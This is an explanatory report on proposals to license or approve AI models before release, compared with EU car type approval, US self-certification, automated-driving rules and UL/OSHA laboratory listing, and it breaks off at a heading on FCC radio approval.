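# Type approval, product listing and the cost of licensing AI models before release

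## What premarket approval means and how it was proposed for AI

Premarket approval is a rule that a product may not go on sale until an authorised body has approved it. The rule applies to medicines, aircraft and, in Europe, cars. Since 2023 legislators, researchers and some heads of AI companies have proposed that AI developers should also need permission before releasing a model. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed design for such a scheme in the United States, defines approval regulation as a regime in which a firm cannot legally market a product, and sometimes cannot develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of experiments that demonstrate its safety. The firm therefore has to prove that the product is safe before the regulator will allow it.

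The United States adopted this rule for drugs after a disaster that *Certified Safe* recounts. In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common drug for strep throat, after checking only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a deadly poison, and killed more than 100 people. In 1938 Congress required firms to submit evidence of a new drug's safety before selling it, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 60 days to refuse. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly outside the United States, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness as well as safety.

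### Three ways to control a risky product

Instead of approving products in advance, a state can let makers certify their own products and then check those products itself, or it can rely on lawsuits after someone has been harmed. Europe and the United States, for example, regulate cars differently.

In the European Union, a new car model needs type approval. A government approval authority, such as Germany's KBA or the Netherlands' RDW, approves one representative design, and the approval covers every unit the maker builds to that design. Under *Regulation (EU) 2018/858*, a technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by the authority, carries out tests and inspections. The authority issues or refuses the certificate and can withdraw it later. The manufacturer issues a certificate of conformity for each finished vehicle, declaring that it matches the approved type. The authority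 must also ensure conformity of production by continuing to check that units leaving the factory match the design.

The United States relies on self-certification, in which the maker declares that the car meets the standard and the state checks and punishes afterwards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, approves no vehicle before sale. According to NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025), the maker must use "reasonable care" in certifying its product and risks a civil penalty of up to $27,168 for each violation. NHTSA then tests new vehicles at random. The American Automotive Policy Council, which lobbies for US carmakers, calls the European system "verify-but-trust" and the American one "trust-but verify". It says many carmakers find the American system stricter, though its members have an interest in that conclusion.

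An ordinary chair needs neither procedure. If it collapses and injures someone, that person can sue the maker, and the risk of being sued gives makers a reason to build sound chairs. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 brings software under this kind of liability by extending the definition of a product to include it, according to the European Parliament's summary. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) states that the directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. In the United States, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Durbin have proposed classing AI systems as products so that injured people can bring the same kind of claim, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

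Premarket approval can stop a bad design before anyone buys it, but it delays every good one. Self-certification avoids this delay, but it works only if the regulator tests enough units and punishes offenders severely enough to deter violations. Liability requires the least work from the state. However, it applies only after an injury, and victims aren't fully compensated when the damage exceeds what the maker can pay. This limit on compensation explains much of the interest in approving AI in advance, since most people who propose it are worried about very large harms.

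### Approving products, licensing companies and accrediting certifiers

The word "licence" covers several kinds of permission. A product approval, such as a car's type approval, applies to one design. A company licence lets a firm carry on a whole line of business. A bank, for example, needs one to operate, and a supervisor can revoke it if the bank breaks the rules. Accreditation applies to certifiers, the bodies that test, audit or approve products for others to rely on, and it involves the state checking those bodies. Technical services hold accreditation, as do notified bodies, the public or private certifiers that EU states designate to assess products under EU law. Some US bills would create an equivalent for AI, the independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor that a government licenses to check AI developers.

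Laboratories also vouch for products directly by listing them, which means publishing a statement that their designs passed the laboratory's tests. A mark on the product shows buyers that it is listed.

If ten developers each release twenty models a year, product approval requires 200 decisions annually, while company licensing requires ten, plus renewals. But company licensing gives the regulator less knowledge of any particular model. Accreditation moves the work out of the government altogether, but it creates a risk of certifier capture, in which a certifier or regulator comes to serve the companies it checks.

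### What a model is and how it changes

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. The developer produces the weights by training, in which the program repeatedly predicts, for example, the next word in a passage of text, and a procedure adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Many proposals use it as a rough measure of capability because a regulator can know it before anyone has tested the model. A common threshold is 10^26 operations.

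Developers usually change a model after releasing it. In a version update, the developer retrains or replaces the model behind a product, sometimes under the same name. A fine-tune is a model made by training an existing model further, usually at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on clinical notes, for example. Who can fine-tune a model depends on how it was released. A developer that keeps the model's weights (its learned numerical values) on its own servers controls access and can withdraw the model. If the developer releases open weights, anyone can download them and run or fine-tune a copy, and nobody can recall the copies.

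A foundation model is one that a developer trains on broad data and others can adapt to many tasks. A frontier model is a model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) narrows the term to highly capable foundation models that could pose severe risks to public safety. The definition includes "could" because a regulator has to decide which models to examine before anyone knows what those models can do.

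### How licensing entered the AI debate

On 19 April 2023 Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, told a Senate armed services subcommittee, "I think we need a licensing regime" for large models, as MeriTalk reported. Anderljung and colleagues reprint a fuller quotation, in which he wanted the government to be able to stop developers from freely sharing tools above a certain size and capability, and to require guarantees of security before release. But his written statement for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), proposes no licence for models, only a duty to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs above 10^27 bit operations and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

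Two months later, before a House committee, he put the training threshold at 10^26 operations. The two figures are closer than they look, because one arithmetic operation on numbers several bits long counts as many bit operations. In that statement, *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Matheny also argued that government safety standards and testing had helped the early aviation, car and drug industries win consumers' trust. The precedent supports standards more clearly than licensing, because American cars have had federal safety standards since 1967 without premarket approval.

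The better-known call came on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appeared before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, he proposed an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away. He also wanted audits by independent experts and specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can replicate itself. This combined a licence for an activity, a test for a product and a role for outside certifiers. He did not want the licence for the models of that time, but saw a need for it as developers approached artificial general intelligence (broadly, AI that matches people across most intellectual work).

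The other witnesses disagreed with him in different ways. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, wanted a review like the FDA's, in which a developer has to make the case that a model's benefits outweigh its harms before offering it to, say, a hundred million people. He also wanted an agency that could monitor products after release and recall them. Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed regulating the technology itself and asked for rules on particular uses, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Senator Mazie Hirono doubted both approaches. She could not picture a licensing scheme broad enough for the technology, and she told Montgomery that a single tool can write a joke or help to commit election fraud. This range of uses makes rules about use difficult, because the maker of a general-purpose model does not know what customers will do with it. Approval has the same problem, because a test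 before release has to anticipate those uses.

The law firm Pillsbury listed Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker among supporters of the idea of an agency. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* concluded that Altman's proposal was not yet ready.

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing AI developers in a framework for legislation. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, dates the framework to 7 September 2023 in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* and lists it as proposed, not enacted. The text on Senator Blumenthal's website would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would need programmes for risk management,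 testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would face strong conflict-of-interest rules.

The framework would mainly license companies, although it includes the registration of information about models. It leaves open whether the oversight body would have to approve each model before release. At a hearing in July 2023, Blumenthal had already proposed a licensing regime for companies "engaged in high risk AI development", according to the Tech Policy Press transcript. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, argued that lawmakers needed to settle definitions before they could license AI firms appropriately.

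Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out the options more carefully. A government could license deployment alone, as it does with drugs. It could also license development, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use models internally long before the public sees them. At either stage it could license the activity or the company. *Certified Safe* proposes approving each model at both stages, following the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for certifying aircraft types. A developer would need authorisation before starting a training run above a compute threshold. During training, the regulator and the developer would draw up a list of requirements and an experiment to test each one. After the experiments, the regulator would set the conditions for legal deployment.

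Later proposals in Congress covered only the largest models. A 2024 framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King would have applied safeguards to only "the very largest and most advanced models" (Office of Senator Reed, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill covering models above 10^26 operations, with a fine of $1 million for each day a developer deploys one without clearance (Nextgov, *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*, 2025). Further bills followed in 2026. By May 2025 Altman had moved away from his earlier position, asking senators for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down" (Fortune, 2025).

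Universal licensing would require premarket approval for every AI model, whatever its size or capability. None of these proposals goes that far. Frontier-only licensing would require approval only for the most capable models. The 2023 framework falls between the two, because its clause on high-risk uses would cover a small facial recognition model that no compute threshold would catch.

### Four questions and the evidence on them

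Whether premarket approval could work for AI depends on throughput, changes, independence and scope.

Throughput is the number of approvals a system can process in a given time. *Certified Safe* presents the small number of models needing approval as one of its scheme's main attractions, since few firms can afford to train a dangerous model. Universal licensing would lose that advantage, and a slow regulator would then delay harmless products along with risky ones.

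An approved model may later be updated or fine-tuned. Requiring a new approval for every change would multiply the workload, but requiring none could leave the model in use different from the one that was approved. The same problem arises in liability law. Product Law Perspective (2026), a law-firm publication, notes that a substantial later modification or update can bring an older product under the new EU liability rules. An AI product may also change while its model stays the same. At the May 2023 hearing, Marcus pointed to AutoGPT, software that outsiders had built to give AI systems access to the internet and to source code.

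Certifiers may lack independence because the companies they check often pay them. Even a certifier with no financial tie to a developer may depend on it for expertise. Anderljung and colleagues warn that a regulator who knows much less than the industry is easier to capture. Their remedies include waiting periods before former regulators can work for the companies they oversaw.

A licensing scheme can cover all models or only frontier models, and a frontier-only scheme needs a test for which models qualify. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the highest-risk activities, where other rules appear inadequate. They concede that better data and algorithms can produce a leading model with less compute, so a compute threshold will miss some important models. It will also cover more developers over time. *Certified Safe* reports that the compute used in training had grown more than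 fourfold a year since 2017, which compounds to more than 64-fold in three years.

The evidence on these questions comes mostly from products other than AI. Legal texts set out who must approve what and which changes require a new application, but not whether an authority meets its deadlines. The operating records of approval bodies are better for that because they give numbers of applications, staff and days of waiting. However, these records cover products with established tests, and AI has few of those, so reviews of AI models may well take longer than the records suggest.

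Experiments and statistical studies can isolate the effect of a single arrangement, such as who pays the certifier. Each covers one industry in one place, and the effect may differ in size elsewhere. Investigations of accidents and fraud show in detail how an approval failed, but they are a poor guide to how often approvals fail because they begin after something has gone wrong. The nearest precedent is the control that governments in China, India and the United States have exercised over AI releases, but it is recent, and a government may hold back a model for reasons that have little to do with safety.

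Calculation is the only way to price a universal scheme before one exists. The total is the number of models multiplied by the hours of work each review takes and the cost of an hour. A tenfold error in any one of those figures produces a tenfold error in the total.

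## How new cars are approved before sale

A company that wants to sell a new car model in the EU must first obtain type approval for the vehicle as a whole. Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, sets out the procedure for cars, vans, lorries, buses and trailers. Separate laws cover motorcycles and tractors.

### Types, variants and versions

Cars belong to the same type if they come from the same company and the essential parts of their body structure are designed and assembled in the same way. A company can include a hatchback and a saloon in one type if they share a floor and front structure, as long as it supplies evidence of the shared parts.

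Variants within a type differ in major features, such as the power source or the number of driven axles, so the petrol and electric hatchbacks are two variants. Each variant contains one or more versions, which differ in details such as maximum weight, engine power, number of seats and exhaust emissions. The company gives each combination a unique code of up to 75 characters.

Because a type is broad, one application can cover cars that differ in engine, weight and seating, which reduces the number of approvals the system has to process. Types are also divided into narrower categories, so a single version with a problem can lose its approval while the rest of the type keeps it. None of the criteria mentions software, so two cars that match on every listed feature can run different programs and still count as the same version, although UN Regulation 156 sets separate rules for software updates.

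A licensing law for AI models would need its own definition of a type, and a model has no obvious equivalent of a body structure. Two fine-tunes of the same model may share nearly all their training and still behave very differently.

### From application to certificate

The company applies to an approval authority with an information folder of technical data, drawings and photographs. The authority and the technical service that will test the car can demand access to its software and algorithms and to documents on how the company developed its systems. Without this access, testers might not discover that a car behaves differently in the laboratory than on the road. The regulation came three years after Volkswagen's emissions fraud became public, and it forbids companies to design cars that meet the requirements only during testing.

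Before approving the car, the authority must verify that the company has arrangements for building every unit to the approved design, because the tests involve only a few representative vehicles. A technical service can carry out this initial assessment of the company's production controls.

The technical service tests those vehicles against many requirements, including those for seat belts, braking, noise and protection against cyberattacks. Where a test procedure allows a range of conditions, the testers can choose any value in the range, so the company cannot tune the car to a single known setting. Computer simulations can replace some physical tests if the company asks and the authority agrees.

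Many parts already have their own approvals. A headlamp manufacturer, for example, can obtain a component approval, and the carmaker can then rely on that certificate. The authority still checks that the carmaker has followed any restrictions on how to fit the headlamps. In step-by-step type approval, the carmaker collects certificates for all the necessary systems and components before applying for approval of the whole car. It can instead ask the authority to assess everything in one operation, or combine the two methods. Step-by-step approval saves work across the industry because one headlamp certificate can serve many car models.

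If the car passes, the authority issues a certificate with a unique number that identifies the country that granted it. The authority must refuse approval if it finds that a car poses a serious safety risk, even if the car meets every technical requirement. It must then send its reasons and evidence to the other countries' authorities and to the European Commission. An AI regulator would need this power more than a car regulator, since standard tests for AI models are less likely to cover every danger.

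In December 2025, the European Commission proposed simplifying the technical requirements and testing procedures for vehicles and repealing the separate laws on vehicle noise.

### Checks on production and on cars already sold

Once production starts, the company issues a certificate of conformity for each hatchback. An employee with authority to commit the company legally must sign it, so the company cannot blame the approval authority for a car that differs from the approved design. Since 5 July 2026, companies have had to file these certificates electronically, and EU countries have had to let the public look them up by vehicle identification number.

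The approval authority checks a sample of cars and certificates to confirm that they match. It must also arrange tests on samples from the factory at least once every three years, unless the rules on a particular subject set their own frequency. If it finds a mismatch, it must either make sure that the company corrects its production or withdraw the approval. Seven years after the last update to a car's file, the authority checks that the type still complies with current rules, though it need not repeat the tests.

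Conformity of production would be much simpler to check for AI models, because copies of a model's weights are identical, while cars from the same factory always differ slightly. A regulator with access to the files could confirm that they match in minutes. Keeping track of deliberate changes to the model would be harder.

A separate market surveillance authority checks cars that are already on sale. It may belong to the same organisation as the approval authority, but the two must work independently. Each country must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 new vehicles registered there in the previous year, and never fewer than five. A country with 2 million registrations must therefore run 50 tests a year, at least ten of them on emissions. The Commission runs further tests at its own expense. If it hires a technical service for this, it cannot use the one that originally tested the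 car.

A carmaker that discovers a non-compliant car must immediately correct the fault, withdraw the car from sale or recall it. If it does not act, national authorities can ban sales or order a recall. They must then notify the other EU countries, which have one month to object. If anyone objects, the Commission decides whether the measure should apply throughout the EU. Repairs are free for owners.

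The Commission can also fine the company up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, but not on top of a national penalty for the same offence. For 100,000 cars, the maximum would be €3 billion. Few AI proposals link penalties to the number of copies in use, and it isn't clear what the unit would be for a model that millions of people reach through one website.

### Why carmakers can choose their authority

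A carmaker can apply for approval in any EU country. A French company can apply to the Dutch authority, RDW, and a Japanese one can apply through a representative established in the EU. EU countries generally cannot block a car that complies with the regulation, so approval from one country lets the company sell the car throughout the EU.

Mutual recognition of approvals for vehicle components and systems extends beyond the EU. Under a 1958 agreement, countries adopt common technical rules called UN Regulations, on subjects such as lighting and brakes. A country that applies one of these regulations must accept approvals that other participating countries have granted under it. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe, writes the rules. EU law incorporates many UN Regulations and treats approvals under others as equivalent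 to EU approvals.

Mutual recognition avoids much duplicate work. If 27 countries each tested the hatchback, the company would pay for 27 sets of tests and could not sell the car everywhere until the slowest authority had finished. But recognition also makes authorities compete for applicants, because the country that handles an application collects the fees. Carmakers prefer a fast authority and may also prefer a lenient one, so an authority known for being slow or strict may lose revenue to its neighbours.

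The regulation limits this choice by allowing a company to submit only one application for each type, to one authority. If that authority refuses, or later withdraws its approval, the company cannot apply for the same type in another country. The same ban applies if the company abandons its application, for example because tests are going badly. The company also cannot rename the car or make a few small changes and call it a new type. It can still choose the most accommodating authority at the start.

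The Commission also assesses the authorities themselves, normally every five years. It examines a random sample of each authority's past approvals, but can spend no more than three days on the premises. Authorities from two other countries also review how each authority supervises its technical services, unless it relies entirely on accreditation. An authority that believes another has wrongly approved a car can refuse to recognise the approval, and the Commission settles the dispute.

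Technical services also have a conflict of interest, because their work depends on the companies whose cars they test. They must be free from financial pressure and may not design, make, supply or maintain the vehicles they assess. A designation lasts at most five years, and the authority must reassess each service at least every 30 months unless an accreditation body monitors it. If the authority assesses a new applicant itself, it must include representatives of the Commission and at least two other countries.

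This separation has exceptions. A carmaker's own laboratory can serve as a technical service for some subjects if it is accredited and separate from the design and production departments. A technical service can also supervise tests at the carmaker's site instead of running them in its own laboratory. These arrangements save money because crash-test facilities are expensive to duplicate. They would be tempting for AI too, because the developer already has the computing hardware and the people who understand the model, but they leave the regulator relying on staff whose employer wants the product approved.

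When a technical service loses its designation, the certificates based on its work normally remain valid. The authority must investigate whether they are sound, and can require their withdrawal if necessary for safety. This avoids stopping the sale of many good cars because of one bad laboratory, but a faulty approval may stay in force during the investigation.

### Self-certification in the United States

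To sell the hatchback in the United States, the company would certify it under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The company would decide for itself what evidence it needs and attach a label declaring that the car meets every standard.

NHTSA buys new cars from dealers and sends them to laboratories for testing. If a car fails, the agency investigates and can order a recall. Manufacturers also have to repair safety defects that no standard covers. The published standards describe the test procedures in detail, so a company can run the same tests before it certifies the car.

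The American system makes testers more independent of manufacturers because NHTSA chooses the car and pays the laboratory. It is also harder for a manufacturer to specially prepare an ordinary car from a dealer than one it supplies for the test. However, thousands of cars may already be on the road when the agency discovers a failure. Recalls reduce the harm, but people may be injured before a recall happens.

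The EU and US systems differ less than their names suggest, because both check cars after they reach the market. Only the EU requires approval before sale. For AI, this difference would matter most for models with open weights, because they cannot be recalled and only a check before release could prevent the harm.

The United States doesn't take part in the 1958 Agreement, and neither side accepts the other's certification. A company that wants to sell the hatchback in both markets has to meet two sets of standards, and may have to change the design as well as repeat tests. Mutual recognition would remove this cost, but makes sense only if cars built to either set of rules are about equally safe.

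### Whether European or American cars are safer

In 2014 the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers, a trade association, commissioned researchers in the United States, Sweden, France and Britain to compare the crash risk of EU and US vehicles. Its members had a commercial interest in the result, since they would have saved money if the EU and the United States had accepted each other's rules. *Comparing Motor-Vehicle Crash Risk of EU and US Vehicles* (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2015) presents the full analysis, and a journal article with the same title (Flannagan, Bálint and colleagues, 2018) presents the central part.

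Comparing injury rates directly would be misleading, because Europeans and Americans drive on different roads and have different kinds of crashes. So the researchers separated the risk of injury in a given crash from the mix of crashes in each region. They used detailed records of crashes that injured at least one person and involved cars from model year 2003 or later, and included only front-seat occupants aged 13 or over. The outcome was death or a serious injury, meaning a score of at least three on the Abbreviated Injury Scale, a standard medical scale of severity.

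They then fitted two statistical models, one to cars built under EU rules and one to cars built under US rules. Each model estimated the probability of serious injury from the same factors, including the car's change in speed, the direction of impact, and the occupant's age and seat belt use. Finally, they applied both models to the American and the European crashes to estimate what would have happened if the people in those crashes had been in cars built to the other set of rules. Rollovers needed separate models because investigators can rarely reconstruct the change in speed.

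The table shows the 2018 paper's estimates of the risk of serious injury or death. The last column gives the probability that the true risks for the two groups of cars differ by less than two percentage points. The paper uses that margin only as an example of what governments might accept as equivalent.

| Crashes | Cars built to EU rules | Cars built to US rules | Probability of a gap under two points |
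|---|---|---|---|
| Front and side, United States | 2.3% | 3.5% | 59% |
| Front and side, EU | 5.2% | 6.5% | 39% |
| Rollover, United States | 12.8% | 7.1% | 17% |
| Rollover, EU | 10.3% | 6.7% | 25% |

European cars did better in front and side crashes and American cars did better in rollovers, whichever set of crashes the researchers used. But the uncertainty is large, and the 95% confidence intervals for all four comparisons include zero. For front and side crashes in the United States, the interval runs from a 5.1-point advantage for European cars to a 2.7-point advantage for American ones.

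The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, drew a stronger conclusion from the result. Its *Briefing* described a typical EU car as 33% safer than a typical US model in front and side crashes on American roads. This matches the central estimates, but they are too uncertain to establish a difference of that size. The 33% figure also excludes rollovers, where the estimates favour American cars.

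The full 2015 report looked separately at avoiding crashes. Flannagan and colleagues concluded that European driver-side mirrors did more to reduce the risk of lane-change crashes, while American headlamps made pedestrians easier to see.

The researchers acknowledged several other limits. The detailed European data came from eight of the 28 countries then in the EU, and people in some of the missing countries wore seat belts less often. The study of injuries in crashes left out pedestrians and cyclists. American and European buyers may choose cars that exceed the legal minimum by different amounts, and consumer crash ratings may influence designs as much as the law does. ETSC's *How safe are new cars sold in the EU?* notes that tests by Euro NCAP, a voluntary consumer rating programme that cannot keep a car off the market, are stricter than the legal ones. Some of the apparent benefit of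 EU rules may therefore come from Euro NCAP.

More basically, the study cannot separate the effect of the rules from the effect of how governments enforce them, because the two regions have different safety standards as well as different procedures. A requirement for stronger roofs would protect people in rollovers whether an authority checked the roof before sale or NHTSA checked it afterwards. To isolate the effect of approval, researchers would need to compare cars subject to the same standards under both procedures. The study therefore gives little support to the claim that premarket approval makes cars safer than self-certification, but it doesn't show that the two are equally good either.

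### Approving cars that drive themselves

Most car tests measure a definite quantity, such as stopping distance, and compare it with a limit. Automated driving systems are much harder to test this way because no fixed set of exercises can cover everything that happens in traffic. Even so, regulators have extended type approval to these systems, which makes them the closest example of how it might work for AI.

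Under EU law, a company can apply for an exemption for new technology if it explains why the technology cannot meet an existing rule and presents test results that show at least equivalent safety. The Commission has to authorise the approval and can limit the number of vehicles. While the company waits, a national authority can issue a provisional approval valid only in its own country, though other countries may accept it. A similar arrangement for AI could let a developer release a new kind of model to a limited number of users before general approval.

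Exemptions are a poor basis for a whole industry, and the rules also had gaps. The July 2024 text of the European Union's regulation still listed "no requirement yet" for systems that replace the driver's control in some special-purpose vehicles.

WP.29 adopted global rules for automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are based on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

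The company must first have a safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from development until the last vehicle leaves service, and an auditor must examine it. The audit is important because assessors can observe only a small fraction of the vehicle's behaviour and need some reason to trust the company's engineering for the rest.

The company also has to test the system in simulation, on a closed track and on public roads. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, lists these as the main methods of validation and a documented safety case as a separate requirement. The methods compensate for each other's weaknesses. Road tests are realistic but rarely produce a dangerous situation. Simulation can reproduce millions of dangerous situations but may misrepresent the real world, so the company has to show that its simulations are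 credible before it can rely on them.

After approval, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles continuously and report data on how they perform. Each vehicle must also have a device that records safety-relevant events. The data help correct mistakes in the original safety case, since experience on the road can reveal situations the developers did not consider.

WP.29 adopted the requirements in two legal forms. The first, UN Regulation No. 185, provides for the approval of vehicles with automated driving systems. It covers passenger cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Countries that apply the regulation will recognize each other's approvals. The second, a global technical regulation, sets requirements but no approval procedure, so countries such as the United States can adopt it and keep self-certification. Requiring a safety case does not in itself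 mean requiring premarket approval, because a government can either demand to see the safety case before sale or require the company to keep it ready for inspection.

The older rules also needed extensive revision because many assumed that a car has a driver and driver's controls. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) counted 92 proposed amendments to 88 existing regulations. According to a Council of the EU paper, nearly 100 UN Regulations were up for modification at the same June meeting. Keeping the requirements current is therefore a large job on top of approving products, and AI changes faster than cars do.

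The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules, but its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, called them a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology (*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, 2026). Authorities have little experience with the new procedure, so its speed, cost and effect on safety are still unknown.

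A safety case would suit AI models better than a list of fixed tests, but it is harder for the approval authority to judge. Almost any competent laboratory can measure a car's stopping distance, whereas an assessor reviewing a safety case has to notice what it leaves out. For the most advanced models, the developers employ many of the people who could do this.

Driving is also a narrower problem than the one an AI licensing body would face. A driving system has a single task and can be compared with a competent human driver. A general-purpose model has no single task and no such standard, so its developer would have to write a separate argument for each serious risk, such as help with cyberattacks, and the regulator would have to decide how much of each risk is acceptable.

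## How laboratories test and list electrical and radio products

A car sold in Europe needs a government certificate, but no federal law requires manufacturers to get approval before selling an ordinary toaster in the United States. Most manufacturers pay a private laboratory to test their products anyway, because shops, insurers and building inspectors want to see the laboratory's mark. Phones, wireless headphones and other radio transmitters do need approval by law, and private certifiers grant it.

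### Underwriters Laboratories and the demand for its mark

In 1893 William Henry Merrill, a young electrical engineer, inspected the electrical installations at the World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago, many of which were new and could cause shocks or fires. The fair ended without a major electrical fire, according to *Our History* by UL Research Institutes, an organisation that grew out of Merrill's work. Insurers, who paid for fire damage, had a direct interest in such inspections, and two of their associations financed a permanent laboratory. Merrill started it with $350 of equipment and signed his first test report on 24 March 1894, according to UL Research Institutes' *129 Years*. The laboratory became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL ("underwriter" is another word for insurer).

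UL published its first safety standard, for tin-clad fire doors, in 1903. In December of that year a fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre killed about 600 people. Merrill was struck by how easily companies could sell fire protection products that did not work, and in 1906 he set up a service to label products that passed UL's tests. By 1923 more than 6 million fire extinguishers carried a UL label, according to UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire*. UL marks now appear on more than 22 billion products a year.

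Insurers, large retailers and governments made a testing laboratory's mark nearly compulsory. Insurers could charge more for a building full of untested equipment, or refuse to cover it. Retailers wanted to avoid lawsuits over fires. Cities and states adopted the National Electrical Code, which a private association writes, and their inspectors came to treat the mark as the easiest proof that equipment was acceptable. Federal workplace rules added another requirement in the 1970s.

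Each of these groups controls only part of the market. A cheap phone charger that a foreign seller mails straight to a customer may bypass both retailers and building inspectors, so it can reach a home without any mark.

Insurers, who lose money when a dangerous product passes, financed the first laboratory, but manufacturers now pay for the tests, and they lose money when a product fails. UL Solutions, which does UL's commercial testing, has traded on the New York Stock Exchange since 2024.

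### How a product gets its listing

To get a new power strip listed, a company sends samples, drawings and a parts list to a laboratory, and the two agree on a standard. For power strips this is UL 1363, which covers "relocatable power taps". The standard specifies in advance what the laboratory will examine and what counts as a pass.

An engineer takes a power strip apart and checks its construction against the standard, including wire thickness, the distance between live parts and the type of plastic in the case. The cord and plug have usually passed their own tests already, so the engineer only checks that the company uses them within their limits. A European car authority relies on an approved headlamp in much the same way.

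Technicians then test the samples, sometimes to destruction. They run the full rated current through the strip until its temperature stops rising, and compare the hottest points with the permitted limits. They apply a voltage far above normal to see whether the insulation holds, and pull on the cord to see whether it comes loose. If a sample fails, the company can change the design and try again.

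If the strip passes, the engineer writes a report that describes the approved construction in detail, with photographs and a parts list. The laboratory adds the strip to its public directory and authorises the company to apply its mark, a registered trademark of the laboratory that the company uses under a contract.

The laboratory's contract with the manufacturer allows inspectors to visit the factory without notice. UL typically visits about four times a year. An inspector takes power strips from the production line and compares them with the test report. If the factory has switched to a thinner cord, the laboratory can make the company correct the affected strips before shipping or remove the mark from them. For serious or repeated failures, it can withdraw the listing. A company that keeps using the mark after that infringes a trademark.

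A power strip is usually legal to sell without a testing laboratory's mark, and the laboratory cannot ban it. The laboratory's influence comes from the retailers, inspectors and employers who refuse unlisted goods.

### How OSHA opened the market to UL's competitors

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety at work in the United States, requires independent testing of some workplace equipment. For years its standards either named two laboratories, UL and Factory Mutual Research Corporation, or implied that only those two were acceptable. In 1973 OSHA issued a procedure for accrediting other laboratories but never put it into practice.

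MET, a testing company in Baltimore, sued, and OSHA settled in 1983 by agreeing to keep working on a rule to remove the two names. MET later went back to court to enforce the settlement, and in December 1987 a judge gave the government 120 days to finish. OSHA published the rule in the Federal Register on 12 April 1988. It deleted the names from 23 provisions and in most cases replaced them with "nationally recognized testing laboratory" (NRTL), a term OSHA's standards had used without defining. Only one commenter, a contractors' group, opposed the deletion. It feared the public would be confused because people relied on the labels of known laboratories.

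OSHA recognised the first laboratory under the new rule in 1989, and 19 companies held recognition by January 2020, according to Intertek's *Testing and Certification in North America* (2020). In *NRTL Standards*, Eurofins, which later bought MET, describes itself as the first recognised laboratory. It also complains that many customers still wrongly think they need UL's approval. UL's competitors can test to UL's standards, so a manufacturer can change laboratories without redesigning its product.

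The current federal rule is 29 CFR 1910.7, *Definition and requirements for a nationally recognized testing laboratory* (eCFR). It requires a laboratory to have the staff, equipment and written procedures to test each kind of product it lists. The laboratory must also inspect production at factories, check in the field that companies use its mark properly, have fair procedures for complaints and produce unbiased reports.

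OSHA's independence test requires a laboratory to be "completely independent" of the manufacturers and vendors of the equipment it tests, and of the employers who have to use tested equipment. OSHA applies this requirement less strictly than the wording suggests. In *Curtis-Straus LLC*, a notice about one laboratory's renewal, OSHA preliminarily found that the laboratory failed the test. But OSHA's policy allows a laboratory to keep its recognition in some cases even when commercial or financial pressures could compromise its results. The test also allows manufacturers to choose and pay their laboratory. Researchers have measured the effects of this arrangement in other industries.

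OSHA recognises a laboratory for particular test standards, so one recognised only for power strips cannot list explosion-proof motors until OSHA extends its recognition. For a first application, OSHA normally reviews the laboratory on site, publishes a preliminary finding and gives the public at least 30 days to comment. Recognition lasts five years. OSHA charges the laboratory the full cost of this work, calculated as staff hours times the hourly cost, plus travel.

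OSHA can end a laboratory's recognition, as it did with Applied Research Laboratories in 2008, according to ISHN's *OSHA revokes ARL's status as a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory* (2008). Under this system, the agency supervises about 20 laboratories instead of many thousands of products. But products that a laboratory wrongly certifies may reach the market long before OSHA's next audit.

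### How the FCC approves radio equipment

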